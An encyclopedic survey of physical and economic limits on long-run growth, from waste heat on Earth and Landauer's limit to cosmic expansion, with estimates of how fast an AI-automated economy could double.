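# Long-run limits on growth, from doubling economies to light-speed expansion and the last computation

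## Kinds of growth and what there is to run out of

Long-run limits on growth are the physical bounds on how far an economy, or whatever civilisation succeeds it, can expand over centuries, millennia and cosmic time. Researchers take growth rates from economic history and work out the limits from thermodynamics and cosmology. These limits include the heat a planet can shed, the light a star gives off and the distance a spacecraft can cover before the expansion of space carries its target out of reach. Advanced AI has made the subject less remote, because an economy that runs on automated labour might double in a few years or less, whereas the present one takes decades.

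The underlying difficulty is compound growth. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), world energy use rose by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024 and is now 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The Sun gives off about 12 × 10¹⁵ exajoules a year, some 19 trillion times as much. If energy use kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would match the Sun's output in roughly 1,400 years. Something has to change before then, but people disagree about what will change, how soon, and how much can still be gained afterwards.

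### Growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year. Its growth follows dA/dt = kA, where A is the quantity and k its growth rate, and the solution is A = A₀eᵏᵗ. The doubling time T is constant, and setting eᵏᵀ = 2 gives T = 0.693/k. This is the basis of the "rule of 70", which says that the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage, as long as growth is slow. The textbook chapter *Exponential Growth* uses the example of a town of 100 people in 1900 that grows by 7% a year. It has 200 people in 1910, 400 in 1920 and, if nothing stops it, about 100,000 by 2000.

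Changing one number in that equation gives other curves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on how fast AI could improve itself, starts from the form that economists commonly use, dA/dt = kAᵖ. With p = 1, this is exponential growth. With p above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the speed at which A grows, so the percentage growth rate rises and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula gives infinity. Growth can also outpace every exponential yet stay finite at all times, as when dA/dt = A log A, which makes A grow as an exponential of an exponential.

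The essay treats the asymptote as a sign that the model must fail before growth becomes infinite. It also raises a practical obstacle, which is that improvement comes in rounds, and a curve can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. That can't happen if each round includes designing and building a new chip factory.

Cubic growth belongs to the same family, with p = 2/3. An example is a sphere of settled space whose edge moves outward at constant speed. The sphere gains territory only at its surface, whose area grows as the two-thirds power of the volume. The volume grows with the cube of elapsed time, so its proportional growth rate is 3 divided by the elapsed time, which falls for ever without reaching zero.

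The table compares the yearly growth rates of a 2% exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve (p = 2) with its asymptote in year 200, and cubic growth that began in year 0.

| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 150 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 190 | 2% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | no value: the curve ended in year 200 | 0.3% |

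In year 150, a cubic quantity and one that compounds at 2% a year are both growing at about 2%, so an observer who measured only the current growth rate could not tell them apart. Cubic growth is fast at first and then slows. Each doubling takes 26% of the time elapsed so far, which is 26 years at year 100 and 2,600 years at year 10,000. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, the cubic quantity grows eightfold, while the compounding one grows about 400 million-fold.

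A growth regime is a period in which growth follows one of these patterns. One regime can follow another, so two centuries of steady doubling are weak evidence about which pattern will apply over the next two thousand years.

### Output, energy, computation and value

Arguments about limits often slide between four quantities that need not move together.

Economic output is the yearly production of goods and services at market prices, corrected for inflation. For the world it was around $100 trillion in 2020. Energy use is a physical flow, and 633 exajoules a year is about 20 trillion watts. Computation is the number of logical operations that machines or brains carry out. Value, in the broad sense, is how good a state of the world is, or how strongly someone would choose it over another. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) define it by choice, so that whichever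 of two possible states a person picks has the higher value for that person. They distinguish value from economic growth because the two have very different upper limits.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed what is now the best-known scale for energy use, ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation commands all the power available on its planet (about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, if that means the sunlight Earth intercepts), Type II the whole output of its star (4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and Type III that of its galaxy (4 × 10³⁷ watts for the Milky Way). In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord added a level for everything a civilisation could ever affect, at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Humanity today uses around a ten-thousandth of the Type I figure.

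A limit on energy limits economic output only if output per joule is also limited, and only if both limits apply to the same place. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) addresses the second condition. People on Earth already pay for satellite services, and part of the value of those services comes from energy used in orbit. If Earth's economy stopped growing at its energy limit while the total economy still grew by 1% a year, the part in space would overtake the part on Earth within about 70 years. The paper also notes that starting a space economy would take decades and a great deal of money before it paid anything back.

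Computation can grow while energy use stays constant, because engineers can get more operations out of each joule. Value can in principle grow while computation stays constant, if people learn to run better programs or arrange the same matter in ways they like more. People disagree about whether value per unit of matter or computing can keep rising for long. These quantities can also move in opposite directions. For example, a war might increase energy use and reduce value.

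A weaker connection does hold. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a finite region of space with finite mass has a finite number of possible states, so ranking them from worst to best takes a finite number of steps. Value would therefore have an upper limit too, but one so far above the economic limit that knowing the economic limit barely helps to estimate it. The argument assumes that known physics is correct and that value depends on physical states, so anyone who rejects either assumption can reject the conclusion.

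People also confuse flows with stocks. Sunlight is a flow, so a civilisation that captures all of it can keep using it at the same rate for billions of years but cannot use more per year. Fuel is a stock, and by far the largest on Earth is the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen usable in fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that it holds 15.8 × 10¹² exajoules, more than twenty million times as much as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium together. It would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 1,900 years if use grew by 1% a year.

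The distinction also affects what "the end of growth" means. Output per year could stop growing while the total number of computations performed, or lives lived, kept rising until the stock of resources ran out. People who accept the same physics can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it, depending on whether they care about the yearly rate or the total over all time.

### Entropy and the price of erasing a bit

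Usable energy runs out, even though the laws of physics conserve total energy. A sealed room at one uniform temperature holds plenty of energy, but no engine inside it can extract any.

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Gas squeezed into one half of a box has fewer possible arrangements than gas spread through the whole box, so its entropy is lower, and it can push a piston as it expands. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny chance fluctuations. Once it reaches its maximum, no process within the system can power a machine.

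Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have. This gap matters more than the energy, as Earth illustrates. The planet radiates away about as much energy as it absorbs, but the infrared leaving its much cooler surface has far more entropy than the visible light arriving from the hot Sun, and nearly all life runs on that difference.

Landauer's limit connects the gap to computing. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Take one bit of memory that may hold 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 whatever it held before. The memory had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has dropped by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. The least heat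 per bit erasure is therefore

Q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that rate, the world's present energy use would be enough for about 7 × 10³³ bit erasures every second. Ordinary computers in 2012 used about a billion times the minimum per operation, so they were far from the limit.

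Much of the argument about the far future concerns two ways to compute with less energy. The first is to release heat somewhere colder, since T in the formula is the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. Empty space is now at 2.7 kelvin and cooling as the universe expands. A computer that could release its heat there would need less than a hundredth as much energy per erasure as one at room temperature, and a later computer would need even less. The second is reversible computing, in which every step can run backwards. Such steps destroy no information, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for them, although real hardware may still lose energy to friction and error correction.

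### Expanding space

Space between distant galaxies is stretching, and Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a rubber band. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, so the Milky Way and the other members of its Local Group, 55 galaxies in Ord's count, will stay together while everything else recedes. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the factor by which space has grown since today, so it stays roughly fixed between distant galaxies as space expands. Dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion, and it makes up about 69% of the energy in the universe. If its density stays the same as space grows, physicists call it a cosmological constant, and distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity will eventually double every 12 billion years.

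A traveller at constant speed adds the same number of light years each year, while the gaps ahead grow exponentially, by a constant percentage. The map distance any traveller can cover therefore has a finite limit, even given endless time. For a light signal that leaves now, the limit is 16.5 billion light years, the radius of what Ord calls the affectable universe. This assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant.

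### The sequence under discussion

Put together, these pieces give a picture of the long-run future with four regimes, each ending where a different resource gives out.

The first phase of growth is fast doubling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches one version for AI capability: doubling at the speed of human research, then faster-than-exponential growth as machines take over the work, then doubling at machine speed, then a plateau. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against such an acceleration in the wider economy, accepts that physical limits such as the speed of light and Landauer's limit will eventually stop growth. But it judges it "very unlikely" that they would block explosive growth this century, because present technology is so far from them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* takes the contrary view that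 growth rates are headed for near zero. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a harsher objection, the "Sustainability Solution" of Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, which holds that fast-growing civilisations are necessarily short-lived, so only those that grow slowly or not at all last.

Once a civilisation uses the whole output of the Sun, it needs other stars for more energy, and its growth depends on how quickly settlers can reach them. Even if they expand at or near light speed, the volume they reach grows only as the cube of time. *Against the Empire* (2008) disputes that an advanced civilisation would expand this way. It argues that delays and noise in communication make a sprawling civilisation less efficient, so a wise one would stay near home and perfect its computing. Others accept the cubic limit on matter but deny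 that it limits value. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers thousands more years of 2% growth implausible but concedes that his case was never meant as a mathematical proof.

Settlement stops expanding when the reachable universe is full, meaning settlers hold every galaxy their craft could get to before the stretching of space cut it off. From then on, a civilisation lives on a fixed stock of resources. This regime depends on dark energy more than any other does. Ord notes that if the expansion of space stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on the number of galaxies within reach, although matter might decay before anyone arrived and other civilisations might already hold much of it.

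The last stage is spending the remaining negentropy, down to the final bit erasure. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that thought could continue forever on a finite supply of energy by running ever more slowly as the universe cooled. Ord thinks this is impossible if dark energy is constant, because it requires structures that grow without bound, but perhaps possible if dark energy is not constant. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a patient civilisation would save its energy and lie dormant until the universe was colder, which they called aestivation. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument for waiting misapplies the physics of computation.

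## The view that growth fades while we are still on Earth

Some researchers expect growth to slow to almost nothing within a few centuries, long before anyone could use all of the Sun's energy output. The best known is Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, who argues that energy use on Earth must stop growing within a few centuries and that economic output must stop growing soon after. He first made the case in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, and later in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), published in Nature Physics. The limit on energy use follows mostly from physics, and a civilisation that stays on its planet can hardly escape it. His argument about economic output is much weaker and depends on how prices behave.

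### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

F(1 − α)πR² + P = 4πR²σT⁴.

Here F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the fraction that clouds, ice and land reflect (0.293), R is the Earth's radius and P is the power that people release. Sunlight falls on an area the size of the Earth's disc, πR², while heat leaves from the whole sphere, 4πR². Dividing both sides by 4πR² gives

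240 + q = σT⁴,

where q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If q is zero, T is 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The real surface averages about 15°C because greenhouse gases trap heat, and Murphy allows for this by adding 33 degrees to the answer.

Today's energy use of 20 trillion watts gives a q of only 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares that with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Murphy then assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, a convenient rate because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. US energy use has grown faster since 1650, at 2.9% a year. The table applies his equation to 2.3% annual growth, starting from today's energy use.

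| Years from now | Energy use (trillion watts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Added warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 300 | 20,000 | 39 | 10 |
| 400 | 200,000 | 390 | 70 |
| 412 | 260,000 | 520 | 85 (water boils) |

Murphy's published dates agree with this. If energy use kept growing at the historical rate, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years, which is also about when the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. It would exceed the Sun's total output in 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, although light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy uses these dates to show that growth at the historical rate has to stop, not to predict that any of this will happen.

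The dates barely depend on the details, because the time needed is the logarithm of the remaining headroom divided by the growth rate. Cutting waste heat to a tenth of what it would otherwise be would delay the dates by a century. Nachtrieb and Smith leave out the greenhouse effect and still get nearly the same answer. They calculate that the number of years until boiling is about 10 divided by the growth rate, or 333 years at 3%. At 15%, the rate at which they say AI's electricity demand has grown over the past five years, boiling is 67 years away. But that figure assumes that all energy use grows that fast, and they estimate that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

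Serious damage would come well before boiling. Balbi and Lingam collect three thresholds from earlier research. Warming of about 6 degrees might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and 42 degrees could start a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet loses much of its water. By their version of the heat equation, growth of 2.3% a year would lead to these levels of warming in about 270, 300 and 370 years. Even at 1% a year, the last threshold is less than a thousand years away. Their model is simple, but it seems to underestimate warming. For heavily industrialised regions in 2100, it gives 0.36 degrees, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in detailed climate simulations.

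Solar power avoids part of the problem, because panels on the ground collect sunlight that would mostly have turned into heat anyway. They warm the planet only by being darker than whatever they cover, and Balbi and Lingam put this extra heat at no more than about 30% of the power generated. But the sunlight the Earth intercepts carries only about 8,700 times the energy people now use, and growth of 2.3% a year would close that gap in just under 400 years. Mirrors in orbit that directed more sunlight at the ground would heat the planet too. Shading the planet from all sunlight would make room for only another 240 watts per square metre of waste heat, which growth would fill in about 17 years.

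A better way out is to move industry off the Earth. The limit comes from the Earth's fixed surface area, but a data centre in orbit radiates heat from its own panels and sends only information to the ground. Balbi and Lingam treat expansion into space as one of three possible outcomes, along with extinction and an end to growth. They also mention moving heavy industry to an uninhabited "service world", where overheating would harm no one. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. If industry can leave, waste heat limits energy use at the Earth's surface but does not determine when growth ends.

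Murphy expects growth to end much earlier than the heat equation requires. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he writes that physical growth will stop "within a century or two at the latest", when waste heat would have warmed the Earth by about one degree. He expects this because fossil fuels were a one-time windfall, few people expect the population to keep growing for centuries, miners have to dig deeper for poorer ores, and ecosystems are already under strain. These are sensible reasons to expect slower growth, but they are forecasts about technology and politics, which are much less certain than the physics of radiation.

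### Output on a fixed energy supply

If energy use does level off, economic output could still grow by people getting more out of each joule, as they have so far. Murphy attributes the world's 3% yearly growth in output to roughly 2% growth in energy use and 1% growth in output per unit of energy. With energy use flat, only the 1% would be left. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he splits this kind of gain into better efficiency and everything else, and argues that neither can continue for long.

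Many machines are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs and already reach a third of the theoretical maximum for white light. Murphy guesses that the economy could become perhaps twice as efficient as it is now, which would take about 70 years at 1% a year.

Computing is a large exception, because computers in 2012 still used a billion times the energy set by Landauer's limit. If output consisted mostly of computation, efficiency gains alone could in principle support 2.3% annual growth for some 900 years from then. At 15% a year, the same gains would run out in about 150 years.

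The remaining way to grow is to shift towards activities that need little energy, such as counselling, professional services or trading art. Murphy imagines that these make up half of the economy when energy use levels off, and that total output keeps growing tenfold a century. The physical half stays the same size, so it is 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, which he thinks is absurd because nobody can do without them and their supply cannot grow. One person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must reach some minimum, after which the rest of the economy must stop growing too. In an example where the low-energy share can't go above 75%, output only doubles after energy use levels off.

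The conclusion doesn't follow, because a share of spending depends on prices as well as quantities. Suppose the quantity of energy never changes, the quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year, and energy stays at 5% of spending because its price rises by 2% a year relative to other goods. Statisticians weight each part of the economy by its share of spending when they measure real growth, so they would record growth of 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9% a year. Energy never becomes free and nobody can buy it all cheaply, yet output keeps growing. Murphy rules this out by treating a fixed quantity of physical goods as if it had a fixed value.

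Murphy's conclusion requires a stronger premise, that the other 95% of the economy cannot grow without more energy. Magnus Vinding, who also expects growth to fade, argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that every economy depends on moving matter or information, and that this takes energy. That shows that output needs some energy, but not that output per joule has a ceiling near today's level. Whether better designs and ideas can keep adding value at fixed energy is a separate dispute. A weaker conclusion still holds. If energy use levelled off and output per joule kept improving only at its historical pace, world growth would drop from about 3% a year to about 1%.

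Other physicists extend the case from energy to materials. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) points out that the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect recycling. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) adds that people disperse materials faster than natural cycles or recycling plants can concentrate them again, and concludes that total throughput has to fall. But recycling plants can purify dispersed materials given enough power and time, so the argument supports a limit on how fast an economy can use materials, but not a date by which its growth must end.

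### Growth rates that may have peaked already

Vinding's main evidence comes from economic history, but he begins with some distant limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach the maximum that physics allows within about 250 years. The economist Robin Hanson worked out that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Vinding adds that after 3,000 years at that rate, each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of one person at today's standard of living. These limits imply that growth must approach zero quite soon by cosmic standards, but not that it will do so while we are still on Earth.

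World output doubled three times between 1965 and 2012, while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. Vinding says that earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. He therefore suggests that the growth rate may have peaked around 1965, and thinks it overconfident to be more than 90% sure that growth will ever be faster than it is now.

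He also tries a model in which growth slows after 1965 in the same way that it sped up before. Growth falls to 1% a year by 2082 and 0.13% by 2992, when the economy is 32 times as large as in 2012. The economy still adds nearly $3 trillion (in 1990 dollars) every year throughout, so its percentage growth shrinks only because the total gets larger.

Vinding admits that the model fits badly. The three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the three after it took 47, but on a symmetrical curve the two periods would be equal. He also accepts that a much faster phase could come first. Hanson, extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth, suggested that the economy might start doubling every week or two sometime this century. Vinding thinks growth would then reach its limits within a century or two. "Near-zero growth" could therefore describe an economy that levels off at a few dozen times its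 present size or one that has expanded enormously first.

### What sixty years of energy data can show

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) tests Kardashev's 1964 assumption that energy use would grow by 1% a year, which would bring humanity to the Sun's full output in about 3,200 years. Gurovich compares this with world energy production from 1965 to 2024, which rose from about 5 to 20 trillion watts, and firmly rejects the 1% curve. Actual growth was faster, at about 2.01% a year, so the rejection is not evidence that growth is fading.

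A straight line fits the data as well as an exponential whose rate is free to vary. The line adds 0.244 trillion watts every year, so its percentage growth falls from about 5% a year at the start to 1.2% now. Each curve accounts for 98.7% of the variation, and a standard statistical comparison does not show that either fits better. But the exponential would reach the Sun's output around the year 3550, while the line would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than a hundred thousand times the present age of the universe.

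Gurovich then describes energy growth as slower than exponential, and suggests this as a reason why astronomers have found no Dyson swarms, clouds of collectors that would capture most of a star's light. The fit doesn't support that, because it doesn't rule out exponential growth. To rule it out, Gurovich relies on Balbi and Lingam's waste-heat limit, which applies to a planet's surface. Gurovich also objects that energy production fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, and that good and bad years tend to come in runs. These facts are evidence against a model in which energy production rises every year, or in which each year's growth is independent of the last, but they are consistent with an exponential trend that includes recessions.

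If a curve doesn't fit sixty years of data, we can rule it out for those years, but we still don't know which of the remaining curves will hold later. Energy production doubled only twice in that period, and it would have to double another 44 times to match the Sun's output. Starting from today's level, the straight line gives about 26 trillion watts in 2050 and the exponential about 34, so another 25 years of data should make it much easier to tell them apart.

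Murphy ran into the same difficulty in 2011, when he fitted curves to US energy use on Do the Math. One curve levelled off at 4.4 trillion watts, while another peaked in 2009 at just above 3.1 trillion and then declined. Both fitted recent decades much better than an exponential did, and he couldn't choose between them from the data. He called this "a severe warning" to anyone who extrapolates the past.

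A curve fitted to past data also cannot predict a change of growth regime. Gurovich acknowledges that the data cover one civilisation over six decades, and that a new technology or expansion beyond Earth could restore exponential growth. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study of how civilisations might collapse and recover, similarly acknowledges that artificial general intelligence or breakthroughs in energy could break the trend in its own growth model.

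### Ceilings and machine labour

An earlier paper in that series covers only the upper limits and makes no forecast. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, reinterpret Kardashev's scale as a "luminosity limit", the most energy that a civilisation could collect from starlight within a region of a given size. No real civilisation would reach it, because no collector is perfectly efficient. Mass sets a higher limit, through E = mc². Over ten billion years the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could consume the star itself might have far more energy. The paper's suggestion that some known pairs of stars might be living systems or machines doing this is pure speculation.

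The paper compares ten scenarios for around the year 3000 with these ceilings. All ten fall below the luminosity limit. Nine use no more than about 30 times today's energy, and two of those use less than today. In the tenth, artificial intelligences spread through the solar system and energy use grows by 1% a year, reaching about 17,000 times today's level. The scenarios show that a civilisation could occupy much of the solar system while using little energy, but not that this is likely. The paper warns of a possible bias, since every scenario includes recognisable humans and a surviving biosphere. Gurovich counts the luminosity limit as another argument against Dyson swarms, but a swarm that captured 90% of a star's light would also be below it.

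Population is the other main reason to expect a slowdown. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which looks for unexciting explanations of why no one has detected aliens, notes that US energy use per person has fallen since 1979. It suggests that a civilisation with a stable population may have no strong reason to use much more energy. That is plausible as long as people do the work and their needs set the demand, but much less so if machines do the work. A company can build more machines without waiting for more people to be born, and each machine needs power.

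Better technology may not reduce total energy use either. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that AI could lower the energy needed for a given output, but that societies have usually used such savings to grow further. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that expensive electricity, more efficient chips or a shortage of training data might slow the growth of AI's electricity demand. They project that if this demand keeps growing at its recent rate, it will match all other electricity use by about 2050. Birth rates would then be a poor guide to how much energy the world uses.

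## How fast an automated economy could grow, and when it would use the whole Sun

If machines could do all the work people now do, an economy could build new workers as easily as new factories. Several researchers think its output would double every year or so until it reached a physical ceiling, such as the heat the Earth can shed or the light the Sun gives off. They argue partly from economic history and partly from data on what industries need to build more of themselves, and the industrial data are the better evidence.

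### Past jumps in growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson divides the human past into three growth regimes: foraging, farming and industry. He estimates that the number of foragers rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Farming thus grew some 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. Hanson writes that another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. His own ratios give slightly slower growth, with a doubling time between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

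His other estimates vary even more. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, a paper he first drafted three months later, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Two jumps are too few to establish a pattern. The figures for foragers measure population rather than economic output, because nobody can measure output that far back. Hanson looks for support in two older regimes, the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but he calls them very speculative.

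*Explosive growth from substitution* describes research suggesting that growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution because production came to depend less on land, which people couldn't make more of. After 1750, population, wages and the stock of equipment all rose quickly, which should have made land scarce and expensive. But land rents stayed nearly flat, so land must have become less important to production, probably because coal and steam power had replaced much of what people used to get from fields and forests.

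Labour could be the next such input. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining, transport and construction are each only a small part of the economy. Hanson therefore thinks only a replacement for human work could speed up growth throughout the economy. The economist Matt Clancy objects, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, that the world has had several transformative technologies since the first Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. That is a good reason to expect little from AI that merely helps people work. But none of those technologies could take over nearly every job, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did.

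### Machines that build machines

A factory owner who buys more machines today also has to hire people to run them. The number of workers grows slowly, so a country that keeps adding machines gets less and less out of each one. If robots and computers did the work, the owner could build more workers too. Doubling everything would then double output, including the output of new machines, so the percentage growth rate would stay the same however large the economy became.

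A simple economy with two industries shows what sets that rate. Suppose machine shops build all the equipment, both for themselves and for steelworks. Each unit of machine-shop equipment builds two new units a year, using 10 tonnes of steel per new unit. Each unit of steelworks equipment makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and a tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

If the economy has 100 units of equipment, the best split is 50 in machine shops and 50 in steelworks. The steelworks make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the machine shops to build 100 new units. Ten units wear out, so the economy gains 90, a growth rate of 0.9 per year. The doubling time is 0.693/0.9 years, or about nine months.

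Making the machine shops twice as productive raises growth only to about 1.23, because two-thirds of the equipment now has to make steel. Even infinitely productive machine shops couldn't raise it above 1.9. Growth is also slower if the economy starts with the wrong mix of equipment. With 90 units in machine shops and 10 in steelworks, there is only enough steel for 20 new units, and the net gain is 10 instead of 90.

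The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest sustainable growth rate for any number of industries. In the usual notation, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x is the list of every industry's output. Ax is the materials and services that industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries can grow in step at the highest rate, and an economy that reinvests everything for long enough will move towards it.

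### A doubling time of about a year

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, put data into this equation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He used US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other, along with data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. He kept the production methods of 2017, the year the tables describe, and replaced only the workers.

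He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly non-stop, doing the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The computing needed to replace a worker is even cheaper. A server and its share of a data centre cost about $425,000 and could replace more than a hundred workers, if the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure for the brain is very uncertain, and plausible values span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The uncertainty about computing is wider than a factor of ten, and AI that needed a hundred times as much could slow growth much more.

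The table starts with free labour and adds one complication per row. It gives the doubling time in years for three levels of equipment use.

| Added in each row | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
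| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

These figures include Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered his growth estimates moderately. His headline figure of "about a year" requires people to reinvest everything. His figure of about two years allows for moderate consumption but requires factories to run around the clock. At today's hours, it would be three years. Even that is far faster than today's growth, and he got similar results using data from other industrial countries.

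Davidson and Hadshar (2025) had already reached a similar answer with rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They note that the world's robot population last doubled in six years, and tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots would double in about a year with current physical technology. Before that, they expect a stage in which AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Both estimates assume that AI can do the work, so their agreement on how fast machines can copy themselves is no evidence that it can.

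### Chips, metals and oil

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, up from 5%. Data centres account for only 0.5%, so he expects that even expensive chips would do little to slow growth.

However, an average for a whole industry can hide a single step that money can't speed up. The most advanced chips depend on a small number of extremely complex machines, and building more takes years. Older chips are easier to make in large numbers, so a shortage of advanced ones might slow growth rather than stop it. In part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are so long.

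Metals seem to be less of a problem. Iron, the metal a growing industrial economy needs most, is plentiful. Copper is harder to supply, because a tenfold larger economy would have to mine ore containing only about 0.15% copper, compared with roughly 0.5% today. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment if the equipment were made somewhat larger.

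Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If the whole economy switched to electricity from solar or nuclear power, its maximum growth rate with round-the-clock shifts would fall from 0.79 to about 0.45 or 0.50 per year, a doubling time of around a year and a half. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, too little to run factories through the night, so growth on solar power alone would probably be slower.

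Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that resources would be a bottleneck, arguing that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. A commenter replied that the food supply limited the population for most of human history. The commenter is right about farming societies, but the history of land rents suggests that they escaped this limit by finding a substitute. An automated economy would need substitutes for oil and perhaps a few metals, and we already know several of them.

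### The first few years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such rapid growth, like the two-industry economy with too few steelworks. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly that mix could change. Binder uses energy production to measure the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. He also requires that people's consumption never falls below today's level.

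With round-the-clock shifts and no construction delays, energy production first doubles in 2.4 years and doubles again in another 1.4. If half of output goes to consumption and new equipment takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. By then the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix.

Investors could start this without redirecting the whole economy. In a simpler model, they put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. With 13% of output, roughly what the US now invests in equipment and buildings, the economy doubles in about five years. With 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Starting with much less money delays the doubling by only a few years, because the automated sector can make up the difference by doubling a few more times.

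### Better technology and accelerating growth

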